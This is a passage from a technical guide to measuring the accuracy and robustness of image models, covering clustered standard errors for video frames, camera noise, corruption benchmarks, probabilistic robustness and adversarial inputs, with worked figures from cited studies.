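| 0 | 1 | 176,126 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 4.2 | about 42,300 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 32.6 | about 5,400 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 95.9 | about 1,800 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 317 | 555 | 1.27 |

An r of 0.01 would be hard to notice, but it doubles the standard error because each frame is correlated with 316 others. At an r of 0.3, the standard error is almost ten times what the simple formula gives.

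The value of 0.3 for r is an assumption, and r can't be calculated from the 94.4% overlap. The overlap describes where the objects are in consecutive frames, whereas r describes whether the detector's results agree on any two frames of a video, including the first and the last. If a detector were equally accurate on every video and its errors varied at random from frame to frame, r would be zero despite the overlap. r could also be high with little overlap, for example if the camera moved fast and fog made the detector fail throughout the video. Still, high overlap is a good reason to suspect that r is well above zero.

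The formula also assumes clusters of equal size. For unequal clusters, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends the average size as a reasonable approximation, but the average is too low when sizes vary a lot. If r is the same in every cluster, m should be the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes, which gives long videos more weight. If the standard deviation of the video lengths equaled their mean, m would double, and the effective sample size at an r of 0.3 would fall from about 1,800 to about 920.

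### Computing a standard error from clusters

With real results, the company doesn't have to guess r. Cluster-robust standard errors, which *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) traces to Liang and Zeger's work of 1986, add up the deviations from the score within each cluster before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) √( Σⱼ [ Σᵢ (cᵢ − p̂) ]² ),

where the inner sum runs over the images in cluster j. If errors are scattered at random, positive and negative deviations in a drive mostly cancel. If one drive goes badly, its deviations have the same sign, and their sum becomes large when squared.

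For k clusters of equal size, the clustered standard error is almost exactly the standard deviation of the clusters' accuracies divided by √k. Suppose the company's 2,000 images come from twenty drives with 100 images each, and the detector's accuracy on the drives has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 7.2 points. The standard error is 7.2/√20, or 1.6 points, compared with 0.5 from the simple formula. The 95% interval, using the t distribution for twenty clusters, runs from 91.6% to 98.4%. The Wald interval, which treats the images as independent, runs from 94.0% to 96.0%.

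The same data provide an estimate of r. Let B be m times the variance of the drives' accuracies, and W the average variance within a drive. Then

r ≈ (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W).

Here B is 0.518 and W is 0.043, so r is about 0.1 and the 2,000 images give about as precise an estimate as 183 independent ones. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) had different numbers of slides from each patient, and for such unequal clusters it replaces m with (n − Σmⱼ²/n)/(k − 1).

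The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters instead of single images, also works for scores such as average precision, to which the cluster-robust formula does not directly apply. *Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) used it on 27,000 trials from 704 household videos. In each trial, a model had to pick the true continuation of a clip from eleven candidates. Each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds drew 704 videos with replacement and kept every trial from each drawn video, so a video drawn twice contributed its trials twice.

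Comparing two models requires using the same draw of clusters for both. *CGOcc* (2026) did this with 150 driving scenes. In each of 1,000 rounds, it pooled the error counts of the drawn scenes and recomputed the average intersection over union from them.

Clusters can also be nested, as when many videos come from one city. For its own collection of street videos, *FactorJEPA* (2026) draws cities first and then videos within those cities, keeping all clips from a video together.

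If the test set is a single long video, block resampling can cut it into blocks of consecutive frames and resample those instead of whole videos. The blocks must be much longer than the span over which errors stay correlated. Suppose the correlation between one frame's result and the next is 0.95 and shrinks by the same factor with each further frame. It is still 0.6 after ten frames but below 0.01 after a hundred, so blocks of several hundred frames are roughly independent and blocks of ten are not. Longer blocks are closer to independent, but the video yields fewer of them. Blocks from one drive also measure only the variation within that drive, not the variation between drives.

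### How much clustering changes published intervals

Maheshwari repeated the bootstrap at four levels: single trials, 4,425 unbroken stretches of activity, 704 videos, and the 352 people who appear in them. The table gives the distance from the score to either end of the 95% interval, in percentage points. The models V-JEPA 2.1, V-JEPA 2 and DINO-WM predict what will happen next in a video. The last row shows V-JEPA 2.1's gain from its prediction module, compared with a copy that doesn't use it.

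| | Trials | Stretches | Videos | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| V-JEPA 2 (ViT-L) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Gain of V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.06 |

For V-JEPA 2.1, resampling whole videos instead of individual trials makes the interval 2.12 times as wide, so the 27,000 trials give about as much precision as 6,000 independent ones. Resampling stretches of video, which is similar to block resampling, produces less than half of this widening, because two stretches of the same video still share the room, the light and the person.

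With about 38 trials per video, the design-effect formula implies an r of about 0.09 for V-JEPA 2.1, 0.02 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.005 for DINO-WM. All three models were tested on the same videos, so r depends on the model as well as on the images. DINO-WM is right only 13.6% of the time, not far above the 9.1% expected from guessing, so its accuracy probably varies little between videos. A value of r measured for one model can be badly wrong for another.

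If videos of the same person were independent, resampling people instead of videos would give intervals of about the same width on average. Maheshwari treats the further widening from resampling people as over-correction, but the extra 6% for V-JEPA 2.1 may reflect real dependence. It is too small to affect any of the study's conclusions.

The effect on significance tests can be much larger. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared the performance of chest X-ray models between groups of patients, many of whom had several X-rays. To check their method, they shuffled the recorded race labels among the patients 100 times. Any difference between the shuffled groups is due to chance, so a valid test at the 5% level should give a significant result about 5% of the time.

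| Measure | False findings, counting images | False findings, resampling patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 13.3% | 6.2% |
| Sensitivity | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| False positive rate | 52.0% | 5.2% |

Treating images as independent produced a spurious difference in the false positive rate about half the time. On the unshuffled data, 1,036 of 1,404 differences were significant with this method, compared with 911 when Lotfinia and colleagues resampled patients.

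The differences in false positive rate expected by chance were typically 2.10 times as large when patients, rather than images, were treated as independent, which corresponds to a design effect of about 4.4. If every patient had the same number of images, the design effect could not exceed that number, but the patients averaged only three to four images each. Patients with unusually many X-rays probably explain why the design effect was larger than this average.

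Accounting for clustering can also make a clear finding doubtful. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* tested polyp models that receive a short caption with each image, and measured how much of the caption's benefit remains when the caption belongs to a different image. The models kept 39.7% of the benefit, with an interval of 27.3% to 50.8% when images were the unit. But many of the 681 images were frames of the same videos. With whole sequences as the unit, the interval widened to 4.9% to 58.6%, and with the loosest rule for grouping frames it included zero.

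The researchers had to reconstruct those sequences from file numbers and the similarity of neighbouring images. Two of the five test sets had no sequence information, so each of their images counted as its own cluster. Even the wider interval may therefore be too narrow.

In the same study, accounting for clustering by patient made little difference to most results on chest X-rays. Resampling 474 patients instead of their 2,113 images moved the limits of one model family's intervals by at most 1.1 points. But for a different model, the interval for the share of the benefit that remains when the caption is wrong widened from 8.9–19.8% to 5.1–22.8%.

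Driving studies now often resample scenes. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does so because its 6,019 test frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds. If r were 0.3, those frames would be equivalent to about 470 independent ones. Scenes can themselves be correlated if they come from the same recorded drive, or log. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) therefore computes intervals by scene and by log, and reports four changes in driving metrics whose log-level intervals include zero.

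### When there are few clusters

All these methods estimate the variation between clusters from the test set, so they are unreliable when it contains few clusters. The standard error is uncertain by about 16% with twenty drives and about 35% with five, even if the drives' accuracies are normally distributed. The t distribution corrects for this by using a multiplier of 2.78 for five drives instead of 1.96. The percentile bootstrap does not include this correction, and its interval for five drives would be about 63% as wide as the t interval.

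Rare, difficult drives cause a worse problem. Suppose the detector is right on 97% of frames in ordinary drives but only 57% in snowy drives, which are one in twenty. Its overall accuracy is 95%. A test with ten drives of 1,000 frames each has a 60% chance of containing no snow. All ten accuracies will then be close to 97%, and a 95% interval from any of these methods will be narrow and exclude the true accuracy. Across repeated tests, the real coverage of these intervals is therefore about 40%. Adding more frames from the same ten drives or running more bootstrap rounds would not help.

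Small numbers of clusters are common. *Language2Drive* (2026), which tests whether driving models follow spoken-style instructions, bases one set of intervals on 19 recordings and a subset on 13. The second test in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* has 14 scenes. Maheshwari did not use the cluster bootstrap for individual types of household task because too few videos contributed to each. Maheshwari instead plotted trial-level bands and warned that they ignore clustering.

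### More frames or more drives

A common response to redundant video is to thin it, for example by keeping every tenth frame. This reduces labelling costs and makes the simple formula less wrong, but it doesn't add information. One can see why by writing the variance of the score as

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p) × [r/k + (1 − r)/(km)].

The second term shrinks as the company labels more frames per drive, but the first depends only on the number of drives. With an accuracy of 95% and an r of 0.1, the standard errors are:

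| Drives | Images per drive | Total images | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 2.12 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 1.61 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1.55 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.54 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.67 |

No number of frames from twenty drives can do better than 200 images from 200 drives. Thinning from 100 images per drive to ten raises the standard error by about a third, which may be worth it if the savings pay for more drives. (The frames should be spread over the whole drive, since neighbouring frames are usually the most alike.)

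If an additional drive costs C and labelling one image costs c, the best number of images per drive is √[(C/c)(1 − r)/r]. If a drive costs as much as labelling 100 images and r is 0.1, the best number is 30, so the company would do better with many drives of 30 images than with a few drives of several hundred. The drives also have to differ in relevant ways, because two hundred trips along the same street would be correlated with one another, and the street would then be the cluster.

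### Does this matter on a fixed benchmark?

One could object that clustering doesn't matter for a public benchmark, where everyone tests on the same 176,126 frames. If detector A scores higher than detector B, A is better on this benchmark, however similar the frames are. *Language2Drive* takes this approach for one of its datasets, reporting results "deterministically for the frozen prediction set", without intervals.

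The objection is correct about what Keller and colleagues call benchmark accuracy, but few people care about those particular 555 videos. A car maker that chooses detector A because of its higher score is predicting that A will also do better on other videos. For that prediction, the videos are a sample, and the uncertainty depends on how many there are. *When the Score Becomes the Target* explicitly states that its intervals describe variation between scenes and logs for fixed, trained models.

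Testing both detectors on the same frames does not remove the problem either. It cancels out the difficulty they share, but one detector's advantage can still be concentrated in a few videos. In Maheshwari's data, the interval for V-JEPA 2.1's gain over its own copy became about 1.6 times as wide when videos were the unit, even though both were tested on identical trials. McNemar's test gave a probability of 1.3% for a 12-to-2 split of disagreements. If ten of those twelve were frames of the same crossing, the result would mainly show that the first detector handles that crossing better.

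## Random noise in the image

Developers usually test how a detector copes with camera noise by adding computer-generated random noise to clean test images and counting the errors. How much they learn depends on whether the artificial noise resembles that of a real camera, and on how many different photographs they use, because noisy copies of one photograph form a cluster, much like frames from one drive.

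### Where the noise comes from

If a pixel in a camera sensor detects μ photons on average during an exposure, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is therefore √μ. A bright pixel that detects 10,000 photons on average typically fluctuates by about 100, or 1%, while a dark pixel that averages 25 fluctuates by about 5, or 20%.

Reading out the pixel adds an electronic error R, whose variance σ² does not depend on the brightness. The camera then multiplies the sum by a gain g. The recorded value Y = g(N + R) has

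mean gμ and variance g²(μ + σ²).

If σ is 5, the dark pixel's total fluctuation is √(25 + 25) = 7.1 photons, or 28% of its signal, while the bright pixel's stays at about 1%. Raising the gain at night brightens the picture but magnifies these fluctuations as much as the signal. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) also lists sensor temperature as a source of noise.

The camera then turns these values into a picture. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, so a step called demosaicing fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. Denoising replaces each pixel with a weighted average of similar pixels nearby, and JPEG compression rounds the image in 8×8-pixel blocks. All three steps correlate the errors of neighbouring pixels.

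Noise in the raw data grows with brightness, but the camera also applies a tone curve that brightens dark areas, and this can reverse the pattern. A square-root curve, for example, would reduce the bright pixel's noise from 100 to 0.50 and the dark pixel's from 7.1 to 0.71. The finished photograph can therefore be noisiest in the shadows, where a pedestrian in a dark coat is already hardest to see.

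Correlation in the noise matters because image networks combine information from neighbouring pixels. Suppose the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 10, and a network averages a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. If the noise is independent between pixels, it mostly cancels, and the average has a standard deviation of 10/√256, or about 0.6. If the noise is instead the same across each block of four by four pixels, the patch contains only 16 independent values, and the average has a standard deviation of 10/√16, or 2.5. This is the same design effect as in the example of drives, with each block of pixels acting as a cluster.

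### The usual test model

Most tests ignore these details. They add an independent draw from one Gaussian distribution to every pixel and colour channel:

x̃ = clip(x + σε), with ε ~ N(0, 1),

where clipping keeps the values between 0 and 255. For *KS(conf)* (2018), researchers made 100,000 test images with this formula and called the result sensor noise. They wanted to know whether a change in a network's confidence would reveal the noise. At σ = 5, it did not do so for two of their networks, however many images they pooled.

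Random noise in an image can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.05 reduced accuracy to about 18% for a model that reads handwritten digits and to about 63% for one that classifies CIFAR images. *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (2016) attributes such losses to training on noise-free images and testing on noisy ones. If the same kind of sensor takes both sets of images, adding simulated noise to the training images may be unnecessary, because a large training set already contains realistic examples of noise.

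That study also found that accuracy under one type of noise poorly predicts accuracy under several at once. On a set of bird photographs, weak Gaussian noise combined with pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, reduced accuracy to 48.5%, almost 12 percentage points lower than with the Gaussian noise alone and over three points lower than with the pepper noise alone.

Denoising results on artificial noise don't always carry over to real cameras. For *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017), Tobias Plötz and Stefan Roth photographed each of 50 scenes at a high sensitivity setting to get a noisy image and at a low one to get a nearly clean reference. Several newer methods that did well on artificial noise did clearly worse than BM3D, an older method, on the real photographs. The experiment compared denoisers, so it didn't measure how much a pedestrian detector's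 accuracy would differ between the two kinds of noise. A company could find out by photographing its own scenes in the same way and running the detector on both versions.

### Corruption benchmarks

Noise is only one way in which an image can degrade. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, covers 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
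- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Software applies each of 15 corruptions at five severities to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, producing 75 corrupted versions of each image. The variance of one corruption, shot noise, grows with brightness, as in a real sensor, but the software adds the noise to the finished photograph and draws it independently for each pixel.

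To score a model, one adds up its error rates E over the five severities s of a corruption c and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mean of these ratios over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. Dividing by AlexNet's errors prevents the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. If a model's error rates under fog are 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and AlexNet's are 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, the ratio is 165/420, or 39%.

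The mean corruption error gives frosted glass the same weight as motion blur, and the most severe fog the same weight as the lightest, regardless of how often a car's cameras encounter each. It therefore does not estimate accuracy in any particular target population. Reweighting the separate error rates by how often each condition occurs on the road would correct this only if the simulated fog resembled real fog.

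*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports the accuracy of several ImageNet classifiers on images with this kind of corruption. The table shows some of these accuracies, in percent. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

| Model | Clean | Shot noise | Motion blur | Snow | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 85.5 | 72.3 | 67.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 |
| DeiT | 84.6 | 75.4 | 70.9 | 69.0 | 70.4 |
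| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 73.5 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.7 |
| SynCLR | 80.5 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 40.4 | 39.7 |
| ResNet50 | 80.1 | 56.3 | 47.6 | 44.3 | 47.0 |

Accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of accuracy under corruption. ConvNeXt is the most accurate of the five models on clean images, but DeiT is more accurate under every corruption in the table. SynCLR and ResNet50 are about equally accurate on clean images but differ by 13 points under shot noise. SynCLR was trained on computer-generated images, and the study suggests that such images lack the blur and noise of real photographs, so models trained on them don't learn to handle either.

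### Many noise draws on few photographs

A developer can easily make a hundred noisy copies of each photograph by adding artificial noise, but most of the results from these copies are nearly redundant.

Let θᵢ be the probability that the model is wrong on photograph i when a random noise pattern is added, and let q be the average of θᵢ over the population. Two things make results vary. Some photographs are harder than others, which gives the between-image variance B = Var(θᵢ). On a single photograph, some noise patterns cause an error and others don't, which gives the average within-image variance W = E[θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)]. Together they make up the variance of a single result:

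B + W = q(1 − q).

Now take n independent photographs with k noise draws each. As with frames and drives, averaging over the draws divides only W, by k, and averaging over the photographs divides both parts by n. The variance of the score is therefore

B/n + W/(nk).

Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, the mean error rate is 10%, B is 0.05 and W is 0.04. The standard errors are:

| Draws per photograph | Total results | Standard error (points) | If all results were independent |
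|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0.71 | 0 |

A developer who treats the 100,000 results as independent will report a standard error of 0.09 points, when the correct figure is 0.71. The resulting 95% interval would contain the true error rate in only about 21% of repeated tests.

Testing 1,800 photographs with one noise draw each gives the same precision as testing 1,000 photographs with unlimited draws. If each photograph is treated as a cluster, as each drive was, the within-cluster correlation is B/(B + W), or 0.56, and the 100,000 results have an effective sample size of about 1,786.

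The developer can calculate the standard error from the spread of the photographs' error rates, as with drives, without estimating B and W separately. This works only if each photograph gets its own independently drawn noise. If the same 100 noise patterns are added to all the photographs, an unusually harmful pattern raises the error on many of them at once. This adds variance to the score that shrinks only as the number of patterns increases.

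If the developer only wants the error rate on these 1,000 photographs, the between-image term disappears and the standard error is √(0.04/100,000), or 0.06 percentage points.

### Probabilistic robustness

The probability that a model stays correct on one image under random noise is its probabilistic robustness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for an image x with correct label y as

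PR(x, γ) = P(f(x + δ) = y),

where f is the model and δ is a random perturbation from a stated distribution that stays within a distance γ. For noise, γ is usually the most by which any pixel may change. In the notation above, PR is 1 − θᵢ. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, requires the model to be right under every perturbation within that distance, including those that random noise would almost never produce.

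Two common summaries of PR over a test set are the average and the share of images whose PR is at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is the tolerated failure rate. They can lead to different conclusions. Suppose detector A fails on 1% of noise draws for every image, while detector B always fails on 1% of images and never on the rest. Both have an average PR of 99%. By the share of images, B looks better at a tolerance of 0.5% (99% against 0%), but A looks better at a tolerance of 2% (100% against 99%).

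The difference matters on the road. If a camera takes ten frames of one scene and only the noise changes between them, the probability that A misses the pedestrian in all ten is 10⁻²⁰, compared with 1% for B.

### Estimating small failure probabilities

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability p for one image is plain Monte Carlo, which means drawing N noise patterns, running the model on each, and counting the failures. The standard error relative to p is about 1/√(Np), so estimating a failure probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million draws. A test with 10,000 draws would most likely find no failures, and its Clopper-Pearson interval would still extend to about 0.04%.

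Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted an older method for rare events, multi-level splitting, to this problem. It requires a measure of how close the model is to an error. For a classifier, they take the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class:

s(x) = max_{j≠y} zⱼ(x) − z_y(x).

The model fails when s reaches zero. Instead of waiting for a failure to turn up, the method moves towards it in stages:

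1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the image and compute s for each.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest s. The lowest value among them becomes the first level, L₁, and the estimated probability of reaching it is 0.1.
3. Draw from these 1,000 copies with replacement until there are 10,000 again.
4. Change each copy by many small random moves, rejecting any that takes s below L₁. (The Metropolis-Hastings rule decides which other moves to accept, so that the copies still follow the original noise distribution, restricted to s ≥ L₁.)
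5. Repeat from the second step with a higher level each time, until the level reaches zero.

The failure probability is the product of the probabilities of passing from each level to the next:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L₍K−1₎).

If six stages each keep 10% of the copies and 40% of the last set are failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or four in ten million. Every factor is large enough to estimate from 10,000 copies.

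The advantage of splitting over plain Monte Carlo grows as failures become rarer. With 1,000 moves per copy, each stage takes about ten million runs of the model. Estimating a probability of one in a million takes six stages, or about 60 million runs, which is not much better than the 100 million needed with plain Monte Carlo. For a probability of one in a trillion, splitting takes about 120 million runs, while plain Monte Carlo would take 100 trillion for similar precision.

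If no perturbation causes a failure, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. A reported zero shows that failures are probably rarer than the minimum but does not prove there are none.

The main comparison used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which proves mathematically whether a failure exists, had already settled 500 test questions about this network and shown that failures existed for 172 of them. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds per question. Plain Monte Carlo with ten billion draws took about three minutes per question and missed the eight rarest failures.

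On images, the method could be checked only where failures were common enough for plain Monte Carlo to estimate their probability. The two methods' estimates agreed in those cases, including for a network with about two million parameters. Images with more pixels needed more moves in step 4, because with too few moves the copies stay too similar to one another, which biases the estimate.

Each estimate for the larger network covered one image and took five to fifteen minutes. At five minutes each, 10,000 test images would take about 35 days. Even then, the uncertainty from the choice of images would remain, because splitting makes the estimate of θᵢ more precise without affecting the variance between images.

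### What PRBench found

PRBench is a benchmark of training methods. Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models with 13 methods on seven datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to a 50-class subset of ImageNet. They measured accuracy on clean images, probabilistic robustness under several noise distributions, and accuracy under attack.

Some of the methods train on random perturbations. The simplest adds uniform noise to each training image, and another, CVaR, concentrates on the noise draws that cause the largest errors. Adversarial training uses perturbations chosen to cause errors, usually with an attack called PGD. A hybrid, AT-PR, searches for perturbations surrounded by a large region in which the model always fails.

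Zhang and colleagues compute PR only over images that the model classifies correctly without noise. They argue that keeping a wrong answer under noise is not meaningful robustness. But a user also cares about the images that the model gets wrong even without noise. Multiplying PR by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that the model gets right both with and without noise. The last two columns of the table show this share for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

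| Training | Clean accuracy | PR at 0.03 | PR at 0.12 | Product at 0.03 | Product at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The table supports this under strong noise. Under weak noise, however, the adversarially trained model correctly classifies about ten percentage points fewer images than the model trained with uniform noise, because it loses so much accuracy on clean images. The products leave out images that are classified correctly only after noise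 is added, but there should be few of these when the noise is weak.

Some of the differences in PR are too small to interpret. AT-PR leads PGD training by 0.05 points at the weaker noise level. The test set has 10,000 images, so the standard error of the PGD figure alone could be as large as 0.07 points, no matter how many times the researchers draw the noise.

The shape of the noise distribution also matters. At a radius of 0.12, the model trained on uniform noise has a PR of 70.5% under uniform noise but 49.3% under Gaussian noise. Part of this gap may arise because the Gaussian noise is stronger, since noise with the same stated radius can differ in average strength. Uniform noise of up to 0.12 has a standard deviation of only 0.07.

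A newer method gives less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples during training. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) tested it on the same type of network and dataset in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. At their strongest noise level, it had a PR of 80.6%, compared with 77.0% for PGD training. At their weakest, it led by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Its accuracy under a PGD attack was 32.5%, compared with 45.8% for PGD training, so a method that improves robustness to random noise can make a model easier to attack.

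### A dispute over the measure

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object to measuring robustness as the share of images whose failure rate stays within a tolerance κ. The choice of κ is hard to justify, and a generous value inflates the score. The evaluator must also choose a significance level α, because a finite number of draws cannot establish with certainty whether an image meets the tolerance. Models assessed with different values of κ and α are hard to compare.

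Mu and Lim also criticise how researchers decide whether an image passes. Some researchers take the failure rate in 100 draws at face value, which is unreliable when the rate is close to κ. Others use approximate confidence intervals, which can mislead when samples are small or failures are rare. They recommend an exact binomial test for each image instead.

As the overall measure, they propose "Tower robustness", the probability that a model is right on a randomly chosen image with a randomly chosen perturbation. This is the average of PR over all images, including those that the model gets wrong without noise. (The name refers to the tower law of probability, by which the average of the per-image averages is the overall average.)

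They then derive limits for this average, T, from the share Q of images that meet the tolerance. Each of those images has a PR of at least 1 − κ, and the others have at least zero. Conversely, each image that misses the tolerance loses more than κ. Therefore

(1 − κ)Q ≤ T ≤ 1 − κ(1 − Q).

If 95% of images meet a tolerance of 10%, T lies between 85.5% and 99.5%. Mu and Lim widen these limits to allow for errors in the tests of individual images. A more generous tolerance no longer automatically helps a model, because it raises Q but lowers 1 − κ.

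However, a developer can estimate T more directly than Mu and Lim's limits allow, by adding one random perturbation to each of 10,000 independent images and counting the correct answers. These results are independent, so the ordinary intervals for a proportion apply. With 9,000 correct, the 95% interval for T runs from 89.4% to 90.6%, and calculating it doesn't require κ or tests of individual images. Mu and Lim's limits also take the share Q from the test set as it stands, so they don't cover the sampling error from the choice of images.

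The tolerance is also worth keeping because T is 99% both for detector A, which fails occasionally on every scene, and for detector B, which always fails on a few. Only the distribution of PR across images distinguishes them, so it is better to publish that distribution than to choose between the average and the share.

Counting images that a model gets wrong without noise can reverse a ranking. Mu and Lim tested six models on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. CVaR training had the highest lower limit, over 90.6%, while the limit for PGD training was only slightly above 80%. In PRBench, PGD training has the higher PR at this noise level, but multiplying PR by clean accuracy puts CVaR ahead by five points, which agrees with Mu and Lim's ranking.

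### When the noise distribution is unknown

All these estimates depend on a noise distribution that the evaluator has chosen. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that the real distribution is rarely known and that uniform or Gaussian noise is usually just a convenient choice. They propose to report the lowest PR over a whole set Ω of possible noise distributions:

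PR_min(x) = inf_{ω∈Ω} P(f(x + δ) = y), with δ drawn from ω.

They search for the worst distribution by training a second network to produce noise that harms the classifier's performance. This network generates coarse patterns from a mixture of several Gaussian distributions and enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image, so neighbouring pixels receive similar noise. They then draw noise from the trained network for new test images and count how often the classifier is still right.

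When no pixel changed by more than 16/255, the results on CIFAR-10 were much lower than under standard noise. As in PRBench, these results cover only images that the model classifies correctly without noise.

| Model | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.3% | 97.2% | 76.3% |
| ResNet50 | 92.4% | 94.9% | 86.8% |

ResNet18 looks more robust than ResNet50 under both standard types of noise, but less robust under the learned noise. An evaluator who chose Gaussian noise for convenience would have picked ResNet18, even though its worst-case performance is weaker.

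The learned noise differs from camera noise, such as that caused by a rainy lens or a hot sensor, though. In this experiment, the second network was trained specifically to cause errors, and it could adapt the noise to each image and its correct label.

Wang and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative. It is lower than the estimates under standard noise, but it is not a guaranteed lower limit. No distribution the search finds can have a PR below the true minimum, so an incomplete search overstates the model's robustness. Their own results show this. Noise that can depend on both the image and the label should be at least as harmful as noise that can depend only on the label, because it has more freedom. But for ResNet18, PR was 76.3% with the freer noise and 64.9% with the label-dependent noise.

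The published uncertainty also leaves out the variance between images. Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.04 points over ten runs for ResNet18's 76.3%, but every run used the same test images. The standard error for new images could be as large as 0.45 points.

The lowest PR depends on which distributions the set contains. If the set includes every distribution within the 16/255 limit, even those that always produce the same perturbation, the lowest PR equals adversarial robustness. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, reduced this ResNet18's adversarial robustness to zero.

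## Adversarial inputs and the limits of random trials

Random noise does not depend on the model, but an attacker studies the model and picks inputs it gets wrong. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes two ways these adversarial inputs break the i.i.d. assumption. They are distributed differently from the test images, because attackers choose unusual inputs, such as a stop sign with carefully placed stickers. They are also not independent, because an attacker who has found one mistake can send the same input repeatedly.

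Suppose a face-recognition lock wrongly opens for one stranger in a million. If strangers arrived at random, the probability of a hundred wrong openings in a row would be 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. But an attacker who finds one disguise that works can use it to open the door a hundred times. Those hundred inputs form a cluster with a within-cluster correlation of 1, so they count as a single trial. A test on random strangers is very unlikely to include that disguise.

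If attackers send a share w of all inputs, the accuracy in use is

(1 − w)C + wR,

where C is the accuracy on ordinary images and R the accuracy on the attackers' images. Training against attacks usually raises R and lowers C. A defence that costs 10 points of C and gains 40 points of R therefore pays off only if attackers send more than 20% of the inputs. For one defended ImageNet model, Goodfellow puts the break-even share at about 7.1%. This assumes that all errors cost the same and that w doesn't depend on the model, although attackers may well prefer the weaker one.

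According to Goodfellow, a developer who already knows the attacks can usually train a model to resist them, but an attacker who adapts to a finished model is extremely hard to stop. A stored collection of adversarial images tests only the easier case, because nobody made those images for the model under test. The images may still fool that model. In an experiment that Goodfellow cites, images designed to fool four networks left a fifth with 0% to 6% accuracy, so keeping a model secret is weak protection.

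### Why noise rarely finds a nearby failure

A model can be right on almost every noisy copy of an image and still fail on an image that looks the same as the original. To see why, treat an image as a list of n colour values between 0 and 1, and the distance between two images as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. Suppose that a flat boundary at distance d separates the image from those the model gets wrong, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every value.

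Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a weighted sum of the n noise values, with squared weights that add up to 1, so its standard deviation is also s, however large n is. The model fails when this part exceeds d. The error rate is therefore u = Φ(−d/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and solving for d gives

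d = −s Φ⁻¹(u).

The noise as a whole is much longer, typically s√n, because it combines n independent values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the typical length is 388s.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | Noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3s | 167 |
| 0.1% | 3.1s | 126 |
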